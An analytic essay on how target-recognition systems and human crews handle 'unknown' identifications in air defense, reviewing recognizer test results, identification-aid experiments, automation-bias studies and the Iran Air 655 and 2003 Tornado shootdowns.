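In the published counts, declining 1,499 of 3,600 profiles removed 237 confusions between sides, or about one for every six rejects. If confusions within a side do no harm, the reject option was worth having only if a confusion between sides is more than about 6.3 times as bad as a reject. This figure is approximate because the two tests used slightly different settings. Whether a commander would accept that many rejects depends on how much time is left for another check.

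Other researchers at the institute did put some value on getting an answer. According to Turnbaugh, an earlier framework by Laine set a maximum error rate and a minimum share of cases that the recognizer had to answer. In *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems*, Leap (2008) assigned values to confidence in the answers and to the rate of non-declarations, and chose the threshold with the highest combined value. Both approaches still require someone to decide how many unanswered cases are acceptable.

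### The vehicles behind a 91 percent average

Turnbaugh reported accuracy separately for hostile and non-hostile vehicles, but gave only a single average for the rate of answering. The counts for each type, out of 360 profiles, differ widely.

| Vehicle | Group | Given no name | Right side, when named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scud launcher | Hostile | 88 (24%) | 92% |
| Smerch launcher | Hostile | 83 (23%) | 99% |
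| SA-6 radar | Hostile | 192 (53%) | 98% |
| T-72 tank | Hostile | 219 (61%) | 95% |
| SA-6 launcher | Hostile | 244 (68%) | 95% |
| Humvee | Friendly military | 148 (41%) | 99% |
| M113 troop carrier | Friendly military | 221 (61%) | 96% |
| Medium Zil-131 truck | Civilian | 86 (24%) | 93% |
| Small Zil-131 truck | Civilian | 108 (30%) | 95% |
| M35 truck | Civilian | 110 (31%) | 94% |

When the recognizer named an M113 profile, it put the vehicle on the correct side 96 percent of the time (last column). But it declined to name three in five M113 profiles. Under a rule that treated rejects as hostile, M113 crews would therefore be in far more danger than the average accuracy suggests.

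The recognizer rejected the T-72 almost exactly as often as the M113, so a rejection doesn't help soldiers tell the enemy's tank from the friendly troop carrier, which is probably the distinction they would most want.

The recognizer rejected 46 percent of hostile profiles, 51 percent of friendly military profiles and 28 percent of civilian truck profiles. The likelihood ratio of a reject is therefore 1.6 for hostile vehicles against trucks, but 0.9 for hostile vehicles against friendly military ones, so in the second case a reject very slightly favors a friend. Combining the two non-hostile groups also hides this difference. Their combined reject rate is 37 percent, which gives a ratio of about 1.2 and would make a reject weak evidence that a vehicle is hostile. That ratio is very close to the 1.25 assumed for an ambiguity reject in the invented raid.

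The test included only two friendly military types, so a different pair could easily have moved the ratio back above 1. A force would have to run the test with the vehicles it operates, and repeat it when an ally brings different ones.

### Vehicles missing from the library

For the novelty tests, Turnbaugh added five Soviet-designed vehicle types that the recognizer had never seen: the BMP-1 and BTR-70 troop carriers, the SA-13 missile vehicle, and the launcher and reload vehicle of the SA-8 missile system. Nobody tested an unfamiliar friendly vehicle, which would be the counterpart of the new friendly drones in the invented raid, so the results cannot give a likelihood ratio for a novelty reject.

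Friend's method, which used distance from the known types, caught 70 percent of the unfamiliar profiles from a single look. It named known vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time when it answered, but it answered only about 23 percent of the time. With ten looks, on known vehicles it always answered and was right about 98 percent of the time, but it caught only 59 to 62 percent of the unfamiliar profiles. Turnbaugh attributes this drop in detection to averaging distances over changing angles, which can bring a wrong type inside its cutoff.

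Turnbaugh replaced the distance test with small neural networks, each trained to separate one library type from the other nine. The combined system did better with more looks. In the table, "usual view" means 6 to 8 degrees above the horizontal, as in the training data, and "steeper view" means 10 degrees.

| Looks at the vehicle | Unfamiliar profiles caught, usual view | Unfamiliar profiles caught, steeper view |
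|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 53% |
| 2 | 70% | 59% |
| 5 | 86% | 78% |
| 10 | 95% | 88% |

A change of a few degrees raised the share missed after ten looks from about 5 to 12 percent. The ten looks also came from successive angles one degree apart, which an aircraft flying straight toward a ship may not provide.

The table also leaves out how many known vehicles the system rejected as unfamiliar. Turnbaugh calculated accuracy only after removing them, so these mistakes did not lower the score. A separate test of the networks alone suggests that such mistakes could be common. The networks rejected 95 percent of the unfamiliar profiles, but also 91 percent of the known ones (3,278 of 3,600). Turnbaugh reports an overall accuracy of 81 percent for this test, but software that called every profile unfamiliar would have scored 83 percent, because the test had five unfamiliar profiles for every known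 one.

### Radar tests from 2025 and 2026

The Air Force Research Laboratory has continued this work with larger neural networks. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) trained networks mostly on simulated radar images because real ones are expensive to collect. The networks had to name ten types of vehicle and reject all others. Three of the other types appeared in training as examples to reject, and the rest appeared only in the test.

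With 250 real images added to the simulated ones, a group of 25 networks scored 0.952 at separating the ten types from unfamiliar vehicles, and a single network scored 0.912, where 0.5 is chance. The group named 92 percent of vehicles correctly when the test contained only the ten types. Accuracy fell to 74 percent when the test also included other vehicles, which the software had to reject. Many of the errors were vehicles it should have rejected but gave one of two names from the library.

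When trained without any real images, the group of networks did worse than a single network. It scored 0.797 and identified the ten types correctly only 35 percent of the time. This suggests that such a group may do poorly at recognizing enemy equipment that a force can simulate but has never recorded.

Flynn and colleagues set the reject threshold where the rate of correct rejections exceeded the rate of mistaken ones by the most. This treats rejecting 1% of known vehicles as being as bad as accepting 1% of unfamiliar ones. Few air defenders would weigh these errors equally, and they cannot work out from the score of 0.952 what the two error rates would be at another threshold.

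Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, studied a less obvious gap, in which the library contains a vehicle but not from the angle at which the radar images it. The data covered 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network, which had no option to decline, trained on images from only one angle for ten types at a time, while for the other 30 it also had images from the angle used in the test.

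| Gap between the two angles | Right name for the ten incomplete types | Images of them given the name of a complete type |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 69% | 26% |
| 30° | 29% | 69% |
| 45° | 9% | 90% |

At the 45-degree gap, a network trained with no images of the 40 types from the test angle did better on the same vehicles, getting 22 percent right. For the missing types, a partly filled library was therefore worse than one with no images from that angle. Shaya attributes this to the network with the partly filled library learning to treat the general look of images from the new angle as a sign of the 30 types it had been trained on from there. That network still identified those 30 types correctly 69 percent of the time, so a user who checked only them would have had little warning of the errors on the missing types.

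A reject option might have caught some of these errors, though Shaya did not test one. The suggested remedy does not require a better network. The radar's angle is always known, so software can calculate how far it is from the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate type, and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. The reason for the rejection would also be obvious to the analyst.

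Shaya also found that the networks relied heavily on the ground around the vehicles. With the vehicle blanked out of every image, one network still identified the right type 63 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. In new surroundings, it was right 23 percent of the time with whole images and 31 percent with only the vehicle shown. This reliance could inflate scores on a novelty test. If the unfamiliar vehicles stand on different ground from the known ones, software may reject them because of the ground. Flynn and colleagues assembled their data by adding vehicles from one collection to another, so their test would be worth repeating with the background removed. The problem should be smaller for aircraft well above the ground.

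### Tests on drones' radio signals

A recognizer can also use the radio signals from a drone's control and video links, provided that the drone is transmitting. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) reports results on 25 types of drone. The recognizer was right 95.12 percent of the time when it had trained on every type in the test, and 96.08 percent when some types were unfamiliar and the right answer for them was "unknown".

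Correct rejections count as right answers, and some unfamiliar signals may be easy to reject, which could explain why the harder test has the higher score. A single score of this kind can also hide the fact that a recognizer often accepts unfamiliar signals. In a test with 90 familiar signals and 10 unfamiliar ones, a recognizer could score 96 percent while giving library names to 4 of the unfamiliar ones.

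*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (Liu, 2026) tested software on 18 known and 6 unknown types of drone. After rejecting unfamiliar signals, the software also sorts them into groups that seem to come from the same type of drone and adds the groups to its library. A base troubled by drones for 17 days, as Langley was, could use this to learn whether the same type kept returning. Somebody would still have to name the type and determine which side the drones belonged to.

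None of these newer studies separately reports errors for friendly, neutral and hostile objects. The 40 types in Shaya's angle tests are all civilian, and Flynn and colleagues give results by vehicle type. To separate these errors for drones, testers would have to record who was flying each one, because both sides may fly the same model.

### Traffic, jamming and crews

Test designers usually choose how many examples of each type to include, and the mix rarely resembles real traffic. Turnbaugh used 360 profiles of each vehicle, so half of the known vehicles in the test were hostile. The reject rate for each type can still be useful for a different mix, but the overall accuracy and reject rate can't be carried over.

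The rates for each type may also be too favorable, because Turnbaugh divided each vehicle's recordings at random between training and testing. Shaya points out that images of the same vehicle from neighboring directions are nearly duplicates, so a random division can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. But the collection of 40 civilian types came already divided at random, so some of Shaya's own scores may be too high for the same reason. The problem may be smaller for range profiles, which can change noticeably within one degree. Testing on a different vehicle of the same type, recorded on another day, is still safer.

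Jamming is a further difficulty. According to *JointHRRP-Net*, researchers tend to test the rejection of unknown targets in range profiles under fairly clean conditions. Its own data covers 12 simulated and 3 measured types of aircraft, with one to four kinds of simulated jamming added to each profile. For the measured aircraft, the jamming carried between about 3 and 32 times the energy of the echo. The test is demanding, but the recognizer had trained on the same four kinds of jamming, so the results don't measure how it would handle other kinds, which an enemy would have every reason to use. The paper also identifies the aircraft only by codes such as A1 and M3, so readers cannot work out which side's aircraft the errors involved.

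These tests treat a case as finished when the recognizer declines to answer, but a crew would still have to decide what to do about the aircraft. The tests do not record whether the crew would have called it by radio, waited for another look, ignored the output or fired. Two recognizers with the same scores could lead to quite different numbers of mistaken engagements if one's display made crews more suspicious than the other's.

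*Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), a study for the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, similarly concluded that recognizers could aid the judgment of pilots and image analysts but not replace it, and that their performance depended directly on how complete their databases were. The board recommended that an independent body test and certify recognizers before the Air Force bought any. For air defense, a certificate would need to list the reject rate for each type of friendly aircraft the force flies, with ambiguity and novelty rejects counted separately.

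## Experiments on people who are told "unknown" by an identification aid

Much of the evidence on how people respond to a missing identification comes from experiments with simulated rifles rather than radar screens. In a series of Canadian experiments, the aid works like IFF for foot soldiers. A device on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. The aid shows "friend" if a reply comes back and "unknown" if none does. An "unknown" target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

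The aid never compares the target with a library, so its "unknown" is not the same as a recognizer declining to answer. But the user faces much the same problem of deciding whether to shoot at something the equipment has not identified.

### How much an "unknown" should count

Suppose half of all targets are hostile and a quarter of the friendly transponders fail. Out of 100 targets, the aid shows "unknown" for 50 enemies and 12.5 friends, so an "unknown" target is hostile 80 percent of the time. If half the friendly transponders fail, the figure drops to 67 percent. A user who considers both mistakes equally bad should hold fire on an "unknown" only when other evidence, such as the uniform, favors a friend by more than four to one when a quarter of the transponders fail, or two to one when half do. Someone who treats an "unknown" the same way in both cases is relying too much on the less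 reliable aid or too little on the more reliable one.

To measure this, experimenters record how often a participant fires on enemies (the hit rate) and on friends (the false alarm rate). They convert each rate to a *z* score, its position on a normal curve in standard deviations, and calculate sensitivity, the ability to tell the two groups apart:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate).

A person who fires on 90 percent of enemies and 10 percent of friends has a *d*′ of about 2.6, as does a person who fires on 97.5 percent of enemies and 27 percent of friends. The two people tell enemies from friends about equally well, but the second is much more willing to shoot, a tendency called response bias. Experimenters can calculate the best bias for a given aid and compare it with the bias people show.

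Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used this method in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). They varied the aid's reliability and told half of their 24 participants what it was. Bryant's summary of the Canadian research program, *Combat Identification (15au)* (2009), reports that participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves. Those who were told the true figure relied on the aid more appropriately. People used the aid more when they trusted it, but their trust did not closely follow its accuracy.

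The researchers could give participants an accurate figure because they had chosen the mix of targets. The figure depends on that mix, as it does with a reject. If only one target in ten is hostile and a quarter of friendly transponders fail, an "unknown" target is hostile 31 percent of the time, not 80 percent. An air defense crew would need a figure for current traffic, or at least a warning that the old one no longer applies.

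The way an aid presents its answer also matters. A second experiment varied the form of the feedback and the way users activated the aid. According to Bryant, these changes affected trust but generally not reliance, so asking operators whether they trust a display may not predict how they use it. A third experiment, by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, compared ways of showing the aid's reliability. Participants distinguished friend from enemy better when a graphic faded as reliability fell, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability and identity than when it separated them.

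### A warning that did not prevent friendly fire

Knowing that an aid has a fault does not always help. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) tested two aids on staff and students playing infantry soldiers at a checkpoint. Each of the two experiments had 24 participants. One aid was a rifle light that turned blue for a friend and stayed dark otherwise. The other was a handheld map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots.

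Both aids helped participants hit more enemies and fewer friends than they did unaided. But every friend in this test produced a blue light and no civilians appeared, so a light that stayed dark reliably meant an enemy. The results therefore don't show how people would handle an ambiguous "unknown".

In the second experiment, which came closer to that problem, the researchers delayed the map by 10 seconds, so a friend could be standing where the map showed nobody. Participants still fired on more than 90 percent of enemies, but friendly fire became much more common. The researchers then told the same participants about the delay, and in the next block of trials the rate of friendly fire did not change significantly.

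This seems to conflict with Wang's finding, but the participants received different information. Users who are told how often "unknown" means hostile know how much weight to give it. Users who are told of a 10-second delay must still estimate where each friend has walked since the last update, which is hard to do while aiming. A recognizer's warning that "performance may be degraded" is probably closer to the warning about the delay. Because the blocks ran in a fixed order, participants may also have settled into a habit before they learned of the delay.

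Another Canadian project suggests that telling people about an aid's bias can make them follow it. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers on the earlier experiments, described the project in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*. The aid was an automatic target detector, and participants who knew about its bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They also detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whichever direction the bias took. It is unclear from Hollands's account whether following the bias made their identifications more accurate.

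### Reading "unknown" as "enemy"

People may treat an unknown identity as permission to attack even when no machine is involved. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, in *What I don't know can hurt you*, asked 2,204 people in five experiments about a military pilot who could bomb a dangerous enemy only by also killing a bystander. Few endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when nobody knew who the bystander was.

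Some increase is reasonable, since an unidentified person near an enemy might be another enemy. The result does not by itself prove that people exaggerated that chance, and answering a survey is different from firing. But it suggests that the word "unknown" can weaken the protection people give to someone who may well be a civilian, which conflicts with the US Defense Department's presumption of protection.

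People's expectations also affect how they identify others. In an experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was a friend, neutral or enemy. When their briefing mentioned a general threat, they reported more enemies. They did not become significantly better at recognizing real enemies, and they mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies, though this effect was marginal. A crew that has just heard of an incoming raid may likewise need less evidence to treat an "unknown" as hostile. As the earlier calculation showed, some of that change is justified if a raid really has begun.

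In another of the Canadian experiments, participants shot more friends when a friend might have a conspicuous feature that normally marked an enemy. When the researchers instead made the enemy's features uncertain, participants shot fewer enemies, but not more friends. The first case resembles the new allied drones in the worked example. Training crews to recognize new friendly equipment may therefore prevent mistakes that more training on enemy equipment would not.

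At least one study used live ammunition. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003), 12 military police soldiers shot at targets while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their rifles carried an identification aid that was either fully reliable or 60 percent reliable. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability significantly affected the results. The test was more realistic than a computer game, but the soldiers knew that nobody would die if they misidentified a target.

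The absence of danger can also make people too reluctant to fire. Participants in pilot studies for the checkpoint experiments worried so much about hitting friends that Bryant and Smith added a story about enemies on their way to attack an orphanage. The error rates partly depend on that story, so they do not reliably predict how often a real crew would fire on a friend.

### Ignoring "unknown" because it appears too often

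Participants in the checkpoint experiments saw only one figure at a time. An air defense crew may have 200 tracks on the screen, and may come to treat an output that alarmed them the first time as routine by the fiftieth.

Suppose each track stays in view for 20 minutes and gets one final result from the recognizer. The crew then handles 600 new tracks an hour, and the number of rejects per hour is 600 times the reject rate. If one person takes two minutes to check each reject, the workload is as follows.

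| Reject rate | Rejected tracks on screen | New rejects per hour | Average gap | People needed to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 6 | 10 minutes | 0.2 |
| 5% | 10 | 30 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 13.5% | 27 | 81 | 44 seconds | 2.7 |
| 42% | 84 | 252 | 14 seconds | 8.4 |

The 13.5 percent rate comes from the invented quiet day, and 42 percent is the ambiguity reject rate in Turnbaugh's vehicle tests. Checking rejects takes up all of one person's time at 5 percent, and at 42 percent it would take more people than many crews could spare, so most rejects would go unchecked.

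More tracks produce alerts if the system raises one after every failed look instead of waiting for a final result. With a 5 percent reject rate and ten independent looks, a track has a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one alert, so about 80 of the 200 tracks would do so. Looks at the same aircraft are rarely independent, so the real number would probably be lower, but combining the looks first would still spare the crew many alerts.

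In peacetime, most of these alerts would be for harmless aircraft. If only one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile and the recognizer rejects 10 percent of the others and 50 percent of the hostile ones, then about one reject in 200 is hostile. The crew would receive about 60 rejects an hour and might wait more than three hours for a hostile one.

People tend to adjust to such odds. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995) that about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were genuine. If a crew did the same with rejects, it would investigate almost none of them. This would save work, but the crew would probably ignore the rare reject that is hostile.

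Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is taking no action while the alarm is silent. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) applied this distinction to pilots' traffic warnings in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated with a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*. Operators are likely to treat a recognizer's reject as an alarm if the display flashes a yellow symbol, and they may treat it as silence if the display leaves the type field blank. The choice of display could therefore lead a crew to read too much or too little into the same output.

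Operators can also lose confidence in an aid that performs better than they do. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with an automated detector's help. The students trusted it at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable detector, unless the researchers explained why it might err. However, the explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. A crew may similarly accept a recognizer's misidentifications more readily once someone has convincingly explained its "unknown" answers.

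Making rejects rarer would reduce the workload, but operators may stop checking the recognizer's names if they are almost always correct. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people follow wrong advice more often when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

### Army cadets and AI advice about aircraft

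In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues also tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, on whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. The cadets judged by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds for each of ten pictures, some with features hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

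The comparison group was 702 young, university-educated people from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that survey, people with the least AI background were slightly averse to AI advice, those with a little more were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and over-reliance leveled off among those with the most.

When the AI gave advice on the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of it in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the civilians. These percentages include trials with correct advice, which made up about half the total. When Kahn and colleagues considered only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The adjustment matters because people have good reason to take advice on a task they cannot do, and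 the civilians got only 52 percent of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77 percent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they describe as a reluctance to trust algorithms. That figure is probably too high. The analysis was supposed to include only trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, that should be about half of the easier trials with AI advice, or roughly 790 for the civilians. They report 1,592, which is close to the total number of such trials. The 45 percent therefore seems to include many trials where participants already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change.

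Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, whether AI or human, as extensively tested rather than still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the one still in testing, so the description did not help the cadets choose. The result suggests that officers may pay attention to a certificate or test result on a recognizer's display, so it is important that this information be true.

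The adviser in this experiment always named a side, never "unknown". The nearest equivalent came in about one round in nine, when participants learned that their team could not be reached. They could not then revise their answer, so the experiment could not measure how the missing advice affected them. A commander cannot judge from the cadets' low rate of following wrong advice whether they would handle an "unknown" answer well.

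### Whether to show the recognizer's best guess

A recognizer that declines to answer usually still has a highest-scoring type, and designers must decide whether to show it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues studied this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), using conservation data and software that passed its uncertain cases to people. They varied whether they told participants that the software had declined and whether they showed them its guess. Participants were significantly more accurate when they knew the software had declined but did not see its guess.

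When software declines to answer because it is unsure, the person is left with the cases where its guesses are least reliable. In Turnbaugh's vehicle tests, accuracy rose from 77 to 91 percent when the recognizer could decline, which implies that its best guess on the rejected profiles was right only about 58 percent of the time. A crew used to seeing correct names would probably trust such a guess too much.

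The rejected guesses were still much better at separating hostile vehicles from the rest than at naming their exact type. By the same counts, only about 16 percent of the rejected profiles had a best guess on the wrong side. Hiding the guess discards that information, so it may be better to show the shortlist for an ambiguity reject. The case for hiding the guess is stronger for a novelty reject, because the guess is always wrong when the object really is missing from the library.

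Experts can misuse even a correct probability. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve the average performance of professional radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own observations. Reading medical images is very different from air defense, but operators could easily treat a reject as independent of their own observations too.

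On the quiet day, for example, a reject raises the chance that an aircraft is hostile rather than friendly to 22 percent. If the operator also notices the odd radar return that caused the reject and counts it as separate evidence of the same strength, the operator's estimate rises to 58 percent, although the operator has learned nothing new. A display could help prevent this by naming the sensor behind the reject and marking which other evidence comes from the same signal.

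## Investigations of friendly and civilian aircraft labeled as threats

Investigators have reconstructed how crews came to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. In each case, a person or a computer reported a definite threat on weak evidence, when "unknown" would have been more accurate. These cases give a rough idea of whether reporting "unknown" would have kept the crews from firing under the rules then in force.

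### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus A300 took off from Bandar Abbas, Iran, for Dubai. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and comments from more senior officers. Fogarty's team compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes, which recorded radar measurements and what many operators did at their consoles.

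| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Altitude in feet | What the crew called the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 | Just after takeoff | "Unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 0649 | 40 | 4,000 | "Unidentified Iranian aircraft", in a radio warning |
| 0650 | 34 | 6,160 | Possible F-14, then F-14 |
| 0651 | 29 | 7,000 | "Iranian fighter" on the military emergency channel, "unidentified aircraft" on the civil one |
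| 0652 | 20 | 10,000 | F-14 |
| 0653 | 16 | 11,230 | F-14, soon reported as descending |
| 0654 | 10 | 12,950 | F-14, missiles launched |

The operator who entered "unknown-assumed enemy" was following a rule that censors removed before release. The rule probably depended on where the aircraft came from, because the crew knew little else about it. Bandar Abbas was both a civil airport and a military base, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the label "unidentified assumed hostile". In both versions, "unknown" carried an assumption of hostility. The nearest equivalent among today's seven labels is "suspect".

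Crews in the Gulf had some reason for the assumption. In the month before, American ships there had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the same area, but most flew high or came from countries not at war, so crews could rule them out without a challenge. A low aircraft out of Bandar Abbas belonged to the small group that crews did challenge, nearly all of which had been military.

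The rules on firing had also changed after an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987. The revised rules made clear that American commanders could act on hostile intent without waiting for the first shot. Most of the text is still secret. A public notice told pilots to listen on the emergency frequencies and warned that an aircraft that failed to answer might be at risk.

### How the unknown track became an F-14

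About three minutes after the aircraft took off, the ship's identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military transponder mode, with the code 1100. American intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit, and another operator labeled the aircraft an F-14 on the large screen in front of the captain.

The airliner had sent no such reply. The ship's main computer recorded only the airliner's civil code, 6760, for the whole flight. US Department of Defense investigators traced the error to a setting on the supervisor's IFF equipment, which accepted replies only from a chosen distance. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the distance setting did not move with it, so the equipment was still accepting replies from the airfield.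 Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far along the surface, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft parked on the ground.

No recognizer was involved. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the ship's Aegis combat system as able to identify an aircraft's type, and its radar operators could not even judge a contact's size. The crew matched one feature to one entry on a list by hand and used that entry's name, as a recognizer without a reject option does.

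The civil code should have raised doubts, but Iranian military aircraft had used civil codes before and sometimes followed commercial routes. Crowe argued that flying in an airway also proved little, since air corridors covered more than half the Gulf and an attacker might choose to fly in one. Both points are reasonable, but together they left the airliner almost no way to show that it was civilian except by answering the radio. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after takeoff to monitor the civil emergency channel. According to *The Fog of War*, a history by the director of the Navy's historical office (Cox, 2018), the ship sent seven warnings on the military emergency channel, three on the civil one and none on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using.

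The crew also checked the airline timetable and found no match. The flight was 27 minutes late, and Cox adds that the room was dark and that the ship and the airport used different time zones. One officer stood up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this.

Eighteen miles away, the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew thought it was the regular airliner. Its captain, David Carlson, heard the F-14 report but judged the aircraft no threat because of its course relative to the Sides, an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. A US Naval Institute article describes the track as not behaving like a combat aircraft. Carlson did not pass on his assessment because, according to Cox, he assumed the Vincennes had a better picture from its more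 advanced radar.

### The descent that the radar did not record

Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he held off. In the last minute, operators reported that it was descending and speeding up toward the ship. The tapes show that it climbed steadily until the missiles hit. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the report was decisive.

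Navy medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. The petty officer who announced the descent was sure that the aircraft was an F-14 on an attack run, and by the end was reportedly yelling. Fogarty also suggested that the petty officer may have read out distances, which were falling, and that others heard them as altitudes.

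Rogers blamed a change of track number. In Cox's account, the airliner was first numbered 4474. The system then adopted the number that the Sides was using for it, 4131, and gave 4474 to an American jet descending toward its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, the answer correctly described the jet, not the airliner. Dotterway (1992) statistically compared the crew's recollections with the tapes in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. Dotterway agreed with Rogers and concluded that stress mattered less than the inquiry's investigators had thought.

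The inquiry's timeline gives this theory some support. At 0652 an operator briefly selected track 4474, then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, when it was doing about 380. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have asked about the airliner by its old number. The theory doesn't explain why several people remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty matched one such memory to the falling wreck, 33 seconds after the missiles struck.

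If Rogers is right, better identification of the aircraft's type would not have been enough. A system also has to match each piece of evidence to the right track, and the stray military code and the reported descent may both have come from other aircraft.

### Whether "unknown" would have stopped the launch

Without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way. As long as it might be hostile, he wrote, the captain had to treat it as he would an F-14. The US Department of Defense inquiry likewise found the launch within the rules, given what Rogers had been told. On this view, an "unknown" label would have changed nothing, because the crew had started with one and it already presumed the aircraft was hostile.

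Crowe probably underrated the effect of the F-14 label. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American task force in the Gulf, cited the F-14 identification as one of his reasons for agreeing to the engagement. The petty officer was convinced that the contact was a fighter before the false reports that it was descending. The label also made it easier to explain away the lack of radar emissions, since an F-14 can fly with its radar off. The lack of emissions was weak evidence anyway, because the Airbus had a weather radar that no ship detected either. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computer, which showed a climbing aircraft with a civil code. Labeling the contact "unknown" might well have saved the airliner if the correct altitude had been displayed beside the label, but probably not otherwise.

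Time pressure made all of this worse. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. Some of the pressure was avoidable. According to Cox, Rogers had taken the ship into Iranian waters against standing orders after gunboats fired near its helicopter, and censors at first kept this from the public.

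Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. He wanted to warn Iran that American forces would presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf to be harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 was cleared to only 14,000 feet on its 123-mile route, so airliners like it would have had to climb over land first. He also proposed showing altitude on the large screens, making the IFF setting follow the selected track, and having radio warnings identify an aircraft by its code and position rather than by a guess at what it was. Crist rejected the warning to Iran and the new wording, saying other channels and an earlier revision already dealt with them.

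### A Tornado classified as a missile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a computer misidentified an aircraft. American Patriot batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board notes that they had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's system displayed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. The public accounts mention no earlier label, so the track's first label may have been a threat class.

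The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) presents the British inquiry's conclusions. Patriot's software recognized missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because the designers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met these criteria. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

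This is an example of open-space risk in a working weapon, because the region labeled "missile" was so large that a friendly jet fell inside it. Suppose one flight in 10,000 looks like a missile at some point. The campaign's 41,000 coalition sorties would then produce about four false missile labels. If the enemy fired no anti-radiation missiles, every missile label would be false.

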